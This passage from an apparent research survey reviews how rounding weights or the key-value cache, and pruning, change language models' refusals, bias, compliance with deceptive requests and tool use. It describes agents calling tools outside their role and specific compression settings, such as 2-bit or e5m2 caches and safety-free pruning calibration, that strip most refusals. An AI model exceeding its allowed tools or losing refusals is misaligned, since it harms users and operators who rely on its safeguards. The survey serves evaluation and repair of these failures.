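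Two broader surveys found no common direction. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 rounded versions of models with the ten originals. Even where a test's overall bias score didn't change significantly, 13% to 14% of answers flipped on BBQ and one other test, and 21% flipped in a test of longer conversations. Significant changes increased bias about as often as they reduced it. Bias also changed differently for different groups, which wasn't visible in the overall scores. In the rounded versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% while those about men rose by 7%.

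Part of the disagreement with Rath and Maliakkal probably comes from scoring. Hua and colleagues took the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer to these questions, rather than having the model write one. On BBQ, the "unknown" option had almost no probability. Under this scoring the models rarely abstained even before quantization, so most flips must have been from one person to the other. The team also stopped at 4 bits, just before the step where Rath and Maliakkal saw the largest change.

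Rounding can also make a model abstain more often. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, tested 50 combinations of model and rounding method on BBQ, including questions whose text contains the answer. In 26 combinations, the rounded model gave fewer biased answers than its original. In 20 of those, it also answered "unknown" more often when it should have named someone. In one 8-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B, biased answers fell by 15.1 points and needless abstentions rose by 16.0 points, while accuracy changed by less than half a point. Only 14 of the 50 combinations shifted bias in the same direction under all five wordings of the instructions.

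### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara tested whether a model that passes such checks still produces stereotypes unprompted when it writes freely. The study plots its results against measured bits per weight instead of the builds' nominal labels. The measured figure is the total number of bits in all the stored weights divided by the number of parameters. For example, a build that keeps 80% of its parameters at 2 bits and 20% at 5 bits averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 bits per weight.

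The "2-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B averages 2.79 bits per weight, with 2.14 in its feed-forward layers, 3.55 in its attention weights and 4.53 in its output layer. A build of Gemma-4-31B with the same label averages 2.22, about a fifth less. The "4-bit" Qwen build averages 5.24, so a safety test on it tests a milder reduction than the label suggests. The average doesn't fully describe a build either, because two builds with the same average can store different weights at higher precision.

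| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.00 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Correct on ambiguous BBQ questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Correct on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge exam | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Stereotyped open-ended answers, independent judge | not reported | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stereotyped open-ended answers, in-family judge | not reported | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

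Refusal and BBQ accuracy barely changed. On the open-ended answers, stereotyping scores rose clearly only with the in-family judge, a smaller Qwen model, and Ferrara treats that rise as provisional. There is no 16-bit result from the independent judge, Claude Sonnet-5, so its figures can't show that rounding caused any of the stereotyping. The original model may stereotype just as often. The 1.13-bit build comes from a separate low-precision version of the model, so the cleanest comparison ends at 2.79 bits.

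CEB, a second benchmark of open-ended writing, provides better evidence of a rise. As precision fell from 5.24 to 2.79 bits, the share of continuations rated as biased rose from 13.5% to 23.0% with the independent judge and from 3.5% to 21.9% with the in-family one. At 1.13 bits the figures were 37.6% and 24.9%. Bias therefore increased by both measures in a model whose refusals held steady, but the larger increase came below 2.79 bits with the independent judge and above it with the in-family judge.

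Letting Qwen reason before answering roughly halved its stereotyping rate, as scored by the in-family judge, at each precision. It made almost no difference for Gemma-4-31B.

The steady BBQ score contrasts with the losses that Rath and Maliakkal found at 3 bits in much smaller models, with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Ferrara also warns that the larger model's training data may have included BBQ-style questions, in which case the steady score would reflect familiarity with the test.

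### Requests to deceive

Agnihotri and colleagues used DeceptionBench to measure how often a model goes along with a deceptive request. The 16-bit Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of 300 cases. The rate was 47.0% at 8 bits, 45.3% with 4-bit AWQ and 53.7% with simpler 4-bit rounding. The model with simpler rounding still scored 82.3% on following ordinary detailed instructions, against 83.3% for the 16-bit model, so it hadn't broken down overall.

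The same build fulfilled only 4.3 points more of the openly harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that subtle, morally grey requests are more sensitive to rounding than severe ones. The 11-point rise in deception is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that deception rose more than harmful compliance is much weaker, because the difference is 6.7 points and its standard error is about 5 points, treating the replies as independent.

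The smaller Qwen3-1.7B failed differently, by producing more incoherent replies. The team marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-token sequences were repeats. On SORRY-Bench, 3.1% of replies were incoherent at 16 bits, 3.8% at 8 bits and 7.6% with 4-bit AWQ, compared with the 42% already reported for plain 4-bit rounding. The damage barely showed on multiple-choice tests, which only compare the probabilities of given answers and so never require the model to write a coherent reply. Accuracy on BBQ fell from 50.4% to 47.8%, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 3 points.

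### Tool use

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as functions that look up a customer's account. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated customer-service conversations. In the telecom version, some tools belong to the agent and others work only on the customer's phone, so the agent has to ask the customer to use them. The main error was calling a tool the agent didn't have. The software rejects such calls, so they do no harm in the test, but they are attempts to act outside the agent's role.

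Gemma-4-31B made this error in 19.5% of its tool calls at 16 bits, 17.0% at 8 and 38.3% at 4. The usual score, the share of tasks completed, hardly changed, falling from 66.7% at 16 bits to 65.4% at 4. The benchmark ends a conversation only after ten failed calls, so the agent usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only tasks completed with at most two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit agents grew from 1.3 percentage points to 16.7.

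Rounding mostly made existing errors more frequent. Only 3 of the 4-bit agent's 1,646 bad calls were to a tool that the original had never wrongly called. The team had the agent read the error message and try again after a failed call, which cut the 4-bit error rate to 2.9%.

The error rate rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task type, one with the first Gemma-4 model and one with Qwen-3.5-27B, where the rate went from 0.26% to 1.21%. A second Gemma-4 model started at 19.3%, almost the same rate as the first, but showed no significant rise.

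Jang and colleagues describe a cliff at 4 bits, but they tested no precision between 8 and 4 bits. On an evenly spaced grid, the gap between rounding levels is 17 times wider at 4 bits than at 8. If errors rose in proportion to that gap, an increase of 18.8 points at 4 bits would correspond to about 1 point at 8 bits, which would be easy to miss in this experiment. The comparison is rough because the 8-bit versions used unevenly spaced values.

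There is stronger evidence of a threshold at lower precision. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three models at six precisions on 67 tool-use tasks, most of them with Polish instructions. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, solved 54 tasks at 8 bits, 48 at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits. If its losses had grown in proportion to the gap between adjacent quantized values, it would have lost about 14 tasks at 2 bits, but it lost 51. The other two models' success rates also fell sharply between 3 and 2 bits, from 46.3% to 14.9% and from 22.4% to 1.5%. But the models failed in different ways. At 2 bits, Bielik-11B mostly invented an answer at the first step, while a smaller model derived from it typically produced thousands of tokens before failing.

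These are losses of ability more than of restraint. Other studies of agents with 4-bit weights found milder changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that coding agents' tool use and typical failures can change even when their final accuracy does not. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) tested two models under five prompts and found that neither 8-bit nor 4-bit weights consistently led to better recovery when a tool was temporarily unavailable.

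### Which behaviours are more fragile?

Refusing openly harmful requests appears to be the most stable of these behaviours. Free writing, abstaining on ambiguous questions and decisions about grey areas seem easier to disturb. This fits results from Hua and colleagues, in which answers the original model was very uncertain about flipped 10% to 20% of the time, while confident answers flipped less than 2% of the time on most tests. A model is likely to be more confident about an obviously harmful request than a borderline one, so its refusal of the obvious one would be less likely to flip.

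The ranking is tentative, because few studies test several of these behaviours on the same builds. Ferrara did so over the widest range of precisions, but has no 16-bit result for open-ended stereotyping. The difference Agnihotri and colleagues found between deception and refusal could be due to chance. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Prejzner tested refusal, so tool use has no clear place in the ranking.

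Some models are large exceptions. The 4-bit build of phi-2 in Kadadekar's audit scored 55 points lower on refusal, while Qwen3.6-27B still abstained correctly on BBQ at close to one bit per weight. The model and rounding method can therefore matter more than the type of behaviour.

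## What happens when the model's memory of the conversation is rounded?

Rounding the key-value cache can remove refusals much more steeply than rounding weights usually does. The main evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who rounded only the cache and left every weight at 16 bits. Several of their models went from losing almost no refusals to losing nearly all of them when the cache's precision was reduced by one more bit. Those models also became very bad at predicting ordinary text, so a perplexity check would have detected the steepest failures and missed only smaller losses.

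Operators round the cache to save memory, and NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache* puts the saving from an 8-bit format at about half. (Some systems delete cache entries instead, which removes parts of the conversation rather than blurring them.)

### Eleven models with rounded caches

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Of these, 1,103 are requests that a model should normally refuse, 541 test whether a model follows formatting instructions, and 250 are harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

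For each token, the software rounded the numbers in the stored vector to an evenly spaced grid between the smallest and largest of them. It then converted them back to 16 bits, which reproduces the rounding error without saving any memory. Real low-precision storage had a similar effect in a small check, where Qwen-2.5-7B refused 18 of 19 harmful requests with an 8-bit cache and none with a 4-bit one.

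Their main measure is the conditional flip rate, the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. It doesn't count requests that the original model complied with and the rounded model refuses.

The table below gives the conditional flip rate on AdvBench, followed by the model's perplexity as a multiple of its 16-bit value. The multiples are calculated from the perplexities Xu and colleagues list.

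| Model | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3%, 6,900× | 80.6%, 10,700× | 80.2%, 8,110× |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2%, 1.03× | 17.1%, 1.35× | 80.2%, 27× |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.6%, 1.10× | 11.4%, 2.6× | 93.1%, 107× |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4%, 1.03× | 20.1%, 1.26× | 83.1%, 42× |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8%, 1.19× | 43.7%, 4.9× | 98.0%, 146× |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7%, 1.09× | 51.6%, 9.1× | 85.5%, 13,800× |
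| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.8%, 1.03× | 2.4%, 2.4× | 87.2%, 3,940× |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.8%, 1.12× | 1.7%, 4.8× | 58.1%, 254× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2%, 1.02× | 0.8%, 1.52× | 91.8%, 335× |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2%, 1.10× | 1.2%, 3.6× | 98.4%, 2,680× |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0%, 1.02× | 1.2%, 1.20× | 50.0%, 9.9× |

With an 8-bit cache, no model lost more than 3.2% of its refusals. Substantial losses began at precisions ranging from 6 bits for Qwen-2.5-7B to 2 bits for Gemma-2-9B and several others.

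The table doesn't support the abstract's description of sharp transitions that standard metrics don't detect. Whenever a model lost more than 40% of its refusals, its perplexity was at least 4.9 times the original, and no model lost more than 15.2% when its perplexity rose by less than 10%. Perplexity also gave false alarms, and not only in LLaMA-3.1-8B. At 3 bits, it rose 3.6-fold in Qwen-2.5-72B, which kept more than 98% of its refusals.

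Qwen-2.5-7B failed at the highest precision, 6 bits, and the failure was obvious from its perplexity. Xu and colleagues write that perplexity rose 1,803 times, but their table lists a perplexity of 1,803 against an original value of 6.52, which is a rise of about 277-fold. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports a similar breakdown in Qwen2.5-7B with simple 4-bit rounding. The model's perplexity reached 18,079, and it did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.

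### How sharp the drops are

Gemma's drop between 3 and 2 bits is the second steepest, after Qwen-2.5-72B's, and a sudden increase in rounding error doesn't explain it. Xu and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the original and the rounded cache, which was 0.103 at 4 bits, 0.367 at 3 and 0.818 at 2. Gemma's refusal rate fell by 0.6 percentage points when the error rose by 0.26 between 4 and 3 bits, and by 91 points when it rose by another 0.45 between 3 and 2. There is no measurement between 3 and 2 bits, so the curve may still be smooth, but it would have to bend very sharply.

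Much less data supports the finding that Qwen starts losing refusals at 6 bits, because the AdvBench runs skipped the precisions between 8 and 4 bits. In a small set of direct harmful requests, Qwen lost none of its 18 refusals at 8 bits, five at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits.

The most closely spaced measurements are of Qwen's ability to follow formatting instructions. It passed 69.5% of these tests with a 16-bit cache, 59.9% at 8 bits, 31.1% at 7, 16.8% at 6 and 16.6% at 4. The 7-bit test ran in a separate session, in which the 16-bit score was 64.0%, but that difference is too small to explain the drop. The gap between rounding levels grows by about the same amount from 16 to 8 bits as from 8 to 7, but the second change lowered the score by three times as many points. The decline therefore accelerated and then levelled off near the bottom, though it would have looked like a jump without the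 7-bit result.

### The quiet losses

The main example of a quiet failure is Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache, where 50 of 328 refusals turned into compliance while perplexity rose by 3%. Its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, so about 44 other requests must have flipped from compliance to refusal. In total, the outcome changed for about 18% of requests. At 3 bits, the refusal rate was 63.5%, slightly higher than the original. Mixtral-8x7B lost 10.6% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its overall refusal rate did not change.

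These flips matter to anyone who relies on a particular refusal, such as one recorded in a safety test, but they don't mean Mistral became much more willing to help with harmful requests in general.

Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a net loss. Its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 88.5% at 4 bits, with perplexity up 3%, and to 74.6% at 3 bits, with perplexity up 26%. The failure at 3 bits is far smaller than the collapses at 2 bits, but whether it counts as quiet depends on how large a rise in perplexity an operator would tolerate.

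### Do broken models comply?

A model with a perplexity in the thousands may not be able to write a useful answer to any request, harmful or not. At 4 bits, Qwen refused only 10.0% of the harmful AdvBench requests but 97.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of excessive caution. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It may instead have written a lot of nonsense, which WildGuard labelled differently in the two tests.

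There is some evidence against the second explanation. Two people labelled 200 replies from four models without knowing which model or precision produced them, counting nonsense as refusal. WildGuard agreed with their final labels on 94% of the replies, and the corrected flip rate for Qwen was 90.5%, almost the same as before. But 200 replies is a small sample for four models and several precisions.

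WildGuard can also make a more damaged model look safer, because it can count nonsense as a refusal. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 18 refusals when the team rounded only its keys to 3 bits, but 8 when they rounded the values as well. A model compares the current token with the stored keys to decide which earlier tokens matter, then reads their values. Sixteen requests lost their refusals only in the keys-only test, where the replies to them averaged 1,137 characters. With both parts rounded, the replies to the same requests averaged 76 characters and were much less coherent, and WildGuard counted them as refusals.

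Most of the requests were short, but operators care most about the cache in long conversations. To check whether length matters, Xu and colleagues put 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia-style text before each request. At 4 bits, Qwen still lost 91% to 100% of its refusals and Mistral lost 1.5% to 13.8%, with no consistent increase as the text grew longer.

### How one large channel damages the others

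The amount of rounding error does not explain why some models lose many more refusals than others. At 3 bits, Gemma's mean squared error was slightly higher than DeepSeek-7B's, but Gemma lost 0.8% of its refusals and DeepSeek lost 51.6%. Xu and colleagues argue that the important difference is which channels the error affects.

Suppose one channel in a layer holds numbers between −10 and 10, while the rest hold numbers between −1 and 1. With its own 4-bit scale, an ordinary channel would have 16 levels spaced 0.133 apart. If the whole layer shares one scale, the large channel sets it, and the levels are 1.333 apart, ten times as far. Only two of the 16 levels, −0.667 and 0.667, lie between −1 and 1. Every positive number in an ordinary channel is rounded to 0.667 and every negative number to −0.667, so 0.1 and 0.9 become identical. If the model's decision to refuse depends on the difference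 between them, rounding has removed the information needed to make it. Rounding distorts the large channel little, because 1.333 is small compared with its range of 20.

Researchers call such a large channel an outlier channel. The problem remains even when each token has its own scale, as in the main experiments, because an outlier still widens the grid spacing for every other channel in that token's vector.

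The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the rounding method while keeping the number of bits the same. KIVI, an established method for compressing caches, gives each key channel its own scale and divides the values into groups of 32. In LLaMA-3.1-8B at 2 bits, it left the mean squared error at 1.07, but the share of refusals lost fell from 58.1% to 17.6%. In Phi-3.5-mini, the error doubled, yet the share lost still fell from 98.0% to 46.0%. Gemma lost only 2.9% of its refusals with a 2-bit KIVI cache, so its drop between 3 and 2 bits depends on the rounding method.

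Qwen-2.5-7B's keys have unusually extreme outliers. In some layers, the largest are more than 250 times the median, compared with about 10 times in Mistral, according to *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression*. Storing the outliers separately lowered Qwen's perplexity to 9.69 at an average of 4.42 bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) traces similar outliers in two reasoning models built on Qwen to bias terms, which are constants that the model adds to its keys. One of these constants reaches 402 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. These outliers fit Xu and colleagues' finding that rounding only Qwen's keys to 4 bits removed 92.2% of its refusals, while rounding only its values removed 0.6%.

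The outliers in those reasoning models come from pre-training. A companion paper, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, proposes that later training determines whether refusal depends on a few places in a model or on many. These claims could both be true if pre-training creates the outliers and safety training determines how much refusal depends on the channels those outliers damage.

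A more ambitious claim in the main study is that refusal signals are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the model's internal state as a whole. The argument treats rounding error as noise of equal strength in every direction of that state. Let α be the average squared strength of the signal in the directions that carry refusal, divided by the average over all directions. The signal-to-noise ratio for refusal is then

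α × the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole state.

Refusal is 100 times more vulnerable than anything else if α is 0.01, and no more vulnerable if α is 1. The algebra is correct, but Xu and colleagues assumed values of α between 0.001 and 0.01 instead of measuring it.

The rounding error along the direction associated with refusal was 8.2 times larger in Qwen's most sensitive layer than in Mistral's, but the total error was also 4.5 times larger. Most of the difference therefore comes from Qwen's layer having more error overall, and a smaller part comes from a larger share of that error lying along the refusal direction.

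### Tests with 8-bit serving software

Although the onset was at 6 bits, Qwen can also lose refusals with an 8-bit cache, and how many it loses depends on the 8-bit format. Xu and colleagues ran the model through vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and sent it 100 AdvBench requests. With the cache in a format called e5m2, 30 of its 99 refusals turned into compliance. With a second format, e4m3, 7 did.

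Both are floating-point formats, which use some of their bits to represent very large and very small numbers. According to vLLM's *FP8 E4M3 KV Cache*, e5m2 has five bits for range and two for precision, while e4m3 has four and three. Between 8 and 16, e5m2 can represent only 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, while e4m3 can represent every whole number. An evenly spaced 8-bit grid from −16 to 16 has levels about 0.125 apart.

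Floating-point levels are much closer together near zero, so an outlier doesn't coarsen the small channels as it does in the worked example. The loss of refusals with e5m2 probably has a different cause, such as coarse rounding of the outliers themselves. This is plausible because, in another experiment, 16.1% of refusals flipped when the team rounded only the largest 5% of channels in Qwen's first layer to 3 bits.

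In their conference abstract, Xu and colleagues describe the e5m2 result as roughly 150 times worse than simulated 8-bit rounding. That multiple is very uncertain because the simulated figure, 0.2%, comes from a single flip among 515 refusals. The 30% loss with e5m2 is less uncertain, since even the low end of its confidence interval is 22%.

It is less clear how many users the result affects. Xu and colleagues describe e5m2 as a standard deployment setting, but vLLM's *quantized kvcache* lists it as one option alongside e4m3 and the model's own number format. The same page recommends choosing the scales with a calibration dataset, a step the study does not describe. NVIDIA's guide uses e4m3 and also requires calibration. For operators who follow this advice, the 7% loss with e4m3 is the more relevant result, and calibration might reduce it.

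### Diagnosing a model

Xu and colleagues turned their explanation into a test that takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. It starts by rounding one layer at a time to 3 bits, with a single scale for the whole layer, and counting the lost refusals. The layer that causes the most flips is the critical layer. The test then rounds the critical layer again, this time with a separate scale for each channel, and calculates the per-channel reduction:

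PCR = 1 − (flip rate with one scale per channel ÷ flip rate with one scale for the layer).

Separate scales reduced the flip rate in Qwen's first layer from 68.8% to 31.2%. That is a PCR of about 55%, meaning they prevented a little over half of the damage.

A related formula applies to the rounding error itself. If R is the range of the widest channel, and the channels that matter for safety have ranges R_c, separate scales remove this fraction of their mean squared error:

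1 − (average of R_c² ÷ R²).

In the example with ranges of 2 and 20, the result is 1 − 4/400, or 99%. If the safety-relevant channels have the same range as the outlier channels, the result is zero.

The team combines PCR with the number of sensitive layers to define three failure modes:

| Failure mode | Where the refusal signal lies | PCR | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier crushes safety | In small channels that share a scale with outliers | Above 70%, few sensitive layers | One scale per 64 channels |
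| Outlier as safety | In the outlier channels themselves | Below 30% | Keep the critical layers at 16 bits |
| Multi-layer dilution | Across many layers | Any | Combine both repairs, or use more bits throughout |

Models with a PCR between 30% and 70% are mixed cases. None of the eleven models scored below 30%, so the study has no clear example of the second mode. The team considers Qwen the closest, but on AdvBench, rounding only its non-outlier channels flipped 75.1% of refusals, compared with 16.1% from rounding the outliers.

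The test can also lead to the wrong repair. Qwen's PCR was about 55% on the small set of prompts used for diagnosis, so the team kept the model's first two layers at 16 bits. On the full AdvBench set, its PCR was 74.2% and only two of its layers were sensitive, which calls for one scale per 64 channels under the team's own rules. With that repair, Qwen lost 88.2% of its refusals at 4 bits, compared with 1.9% when its first two layers stayed at 16 bits.

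Xu and colleagues report that PCR predicted the right direction for all nine of their main models and for a held-out tenth, OLMo-2. But every PCR was above 30%, so the prediction was always that finer scales would help. A model for which PCR predicted no benefit would have been a harder check.

Gemma's PCR of 100% is based on about three flips, because rounding its most sensitive layer alone caused so few. When the team drew random sets of 20 AdvBench requests, 95.8% of the sets contained no flips for that layer, which leaves PCR undefined for those sets.

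### Repairing the cache

The chosen repairs reduced losses in every model that had a substantial problem. Recovery is the share of lost refusals that a repair prevented.

| Model and cache | Repair | Refusals lost before | After | Recovery | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 97.8% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 3% |
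| Mistral-Small-24B, 2 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 46.2% | 2.5% | 94.5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 51.6% | 7.6% | 85.3% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 84.2% | 47% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 19.9% | 5.4% | 72.6% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 10.2% | 4.2% | 59.0% | 3% |
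| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 15.2% | 7.3% | 52.0% | 3% |

The repairs worked best on the obvious collapses and worst on the subtle losses in Mixtral and Mistral. This may be because many of the subtle losses involve requests the model was already close to answering, where even a small remaining error could change its decision.

A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests helped Mistral more than any change to the cache, cutting the share of refusals lost at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%. The published percentages imply that the 16-bit Mistral refused about 512 of the 520 requests with this prompt, up from 328 without it, so many fewer of its decisions were close. The prompt helped Qwen much less, and Qwen still lost 79.9% of its refusals at 4 bits. At 2 bits, the prompt raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's losses from 58.1% to 74.4%, possibly because the model also had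 to read the instruction from a badly damaged cache.

Another repair, called rotation, mixes the channels before rounding so that no single channel dominates the scale. With a 2-bit cache, rotation cut Gemma's losses from 91.7% to zero and Mistral's from 80.2% to 47.3%, but raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%.

Keeping more layers at 16 bits doesn't always preserve more refusals. Qwen lost 0.6% of its refusals when the first three layers stayed at 16 bits, but 5.8% when the fourth did too. In a smaller test of Mistral with 3-bit rounding, rounding only the first four layers flipped 81.6% of refusals, while rounding all 32 flipped 60.5%. Xu and colleagues suspect that accurate layers feeding into rounded ones can create a harmful mismatch, but they haven't tested this directly.

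LLaMA-3.1-8B fits the scheme worst. Given its PCR of 70%, finer scales should have helped, but in a 3-bit test on the small prompt set, using one scale per 64 channels increased its flips by 45.8%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to multi-layer dilution. Their rule for dilution requires at least four layers that each flip more than 20% of refusals on their own, but none of LLaMA's 32 layers did, and only three flipped more than 10%. The failed prediction mattered little in practice, because LLaMA lost only about four refusals at 4 bits with the milder rounding used in the main experiments. Still, it shows that PCR can't replace a test of refusals on the repaired model.

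## What happens when parameters are pruned or a smaller model is trained?

Pruning can make a model refuse less and stereotype more. In the study with the widest range of pruning levels, stereotyping rose sharply between two neighbouring levels in all three models, although in one of them this was because the model had collapsed into guessing. Distilled student models also tend to comply with more harmful requests than they did before distillation, but the evidence suggests that this is mainly due to the extra training rather than to having fewer parameters.

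### How a pruning method chooses weights

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Many recent studies use Wanda, which also considers how active each weight's input is. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, give its score for the weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, as

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖.

Here ‖X_j‖ measures the overall size of input j as the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in a calibration text. For each output, Wanda sets the lowest-scoring share of the incoming weights to zero. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 scores 1.0. Wanda would therefore remove the 0.5 weight before the 0.1 weight, the reverse of the order in magnitude pruning.

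The score therefore depends on the calibration text. An input might stay near zero on ordinary text and become large only when a user asks for something harmful. If the calibration text contains no harmful requests, even large weights on that input will score close to zero, and Wanda will remove them. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, calibrated Wanda on 128 passages from C4, a collection of web pages, and those passages may not contain any refusals.

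In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested whether the text used to calibrate pruning affects safety. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, calibrating it either on refusals or on instructions with the safety-related prompts filtered out. Attacks succeeded more often with the filtered instructions in seven of eight comparisons and equally often in the eighth. Attacks using character strings designed to defeat refusals succeeded 9% of the time on the original Llama-2, 13% after pruning with refusals and 24% after pruning with the filtered instructions. For Llama-3, the figures were 1%, 4% and 13%.

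Each test had only 100 requests, so the individual differences are uncertain. The refusals used for calibration were responses to other requests from the same benchmark, so they might protect a model less well against different kinds of harmful request.

### An early result in the other direction

In 2024, Hasan and colleagues found signs that light pruning might make models safer. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter models, then tested the models on 2,250 prompts made by putting 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates. Llama-2-Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm when they removed 20% of these weights, but at 30% it fell below the original rate. Vicuna 1.3 also improved with up to 20% of the weights removed, and Mistral Instruct v0.2 hardly changed.

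The effect was much smaller for AdvBench requests in the same templates. Llama-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning, 5,706 at 20% pruning and 5,695 at 30%. Perplexity rose slowly throughout, by 4.6% in total.

Hasan and colleagues suggest that light pruning shifts the model's attention from the template to the harmful task inside it. Pruning every layer, or only the feed-forward layers, made Llama-2 less resistant than pruning only the attention layers. Later studies mostly pruned more of the network, and most found losses in safety.

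### Where the losses begin

Rath and Maliakkal used the same ambiguous BBQ questions as in their work on rounding and tested four pruning levels, which is enough to look for a threshold. The table gives the share of questions with no biased answers before pruning that drew at least one stereotyped answer in five runs after pruning with Wanda.

| Model | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | Perplexity rise at 50% | At 70% |
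|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 58.8% | 46.5% | 657% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 6.7% | 41.1% | 55.0% | 3.5% | 62.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.1% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 47.8% | 27.6% | 337% |

The share of weights removed is a slightly misleading horizontal axis, because Wanda removes the least important weights first. A weight's score is exactly the size of the change in output, measured on the calibration text, when that weight is removed. If these changes are unrelated, the total squared error is the sum of their squares. If the scores are also spread evenly from zero to some maximum, removing a share s of the weights causes a total squared error proportional to s³. Going from 50% to 70% then multiplies this error by (0.7 ÷ 0.5)³, or about 2.7.

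If stereotyping had grown in proportion to this error, Gemma's rate would have risen from 1.3% to 3.6%, but it reached 58.8%. Phi's would have risen from 7.9% to about 22%, but it reached 47.8%. Gemma therefore shows strong signs of a threshold, and Phi shows weaker ones. Mistral's jump came earlier, between 30% and 50%. Proportional growth would have taken its rate from 6.7% to 31%, so a threshold isn't needed to explain most of its rise to 41.1%.

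Gemma's abrupt jump doesn't show that the model had become prejudiced, because its answers were split about as evenly as random guesses among three options would be. With 70% of its weights removed, it gave the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time, "unknown" 33.7% of the time and the other person 33.1% of the time. The 58.8% figure is also consistent with guessing, because a question counted if any of five runs gave a stereotyped answer. That would happen 87% of the time if the five guesses were independent and 33% of the time if they were identical. Perplexity had risen more than sevenfold, so the failure was easy to detect.

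Mistral at 50% pruning shows a much clearer increase in bias. Its stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%, well above the guessing rate, while its perplexity rose by only 3.5%. The same researchers' 3-bit version of Mistral showed less than half as much new stereotyping, despite a larger rise in perplexity.

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that careful pruning is more dangerous than careless pruning, because it keeps the text fluent and so hides the damage. At 50% pruning, their conclusion holds only for Mistral, since the overall rate of stereotyped answers hardly changed in Gemma or Phi. Careless pruning is easier to notice. For example, removing 30% of Mistral's weights at random raised its perplexity from 4.4 to 41,554.

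Setting scattered weights to zero also saved no storage or time in tests on Apple hardware, because the software still stored and multiplied the zeros. To save either, an operator needs special support for sparse models or a pruning method that removes whole parts of the network.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, also report thresholds, but on much weaker evidence. They removed the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights in six models and sent each version 100 harmful prompts. Compared with the unpruned models, Llama-3.1-8B refused one fewer prompt at 10% and four fewer at 20%, and Qwen-2.5-7B refused two fewer at 10% and seven fewer at 20%. They describe both as nonlinear transitions. In three of the other models, pruning the second 10% reduced refusals by less than pruning the first. Mistral-7B, for example, refused seven fewer prompts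 at both levels. Across all six models, refusals fell by 28 at 10% and 44 at 20%, so doubling the pruning less than doubled the loss.

The figures also imply that lost and gained refusals almost cancelled out. At 20%, 84 decisions flipped across the six models. If 44 were lost refusals, the other 40 went from compliance to refusal. At 10%, the models gained 35 refusals and lost 28. The detector counted any reply containing a word such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, so it may also have missed harmful replies with a warning.

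### Pruning with safety in mind

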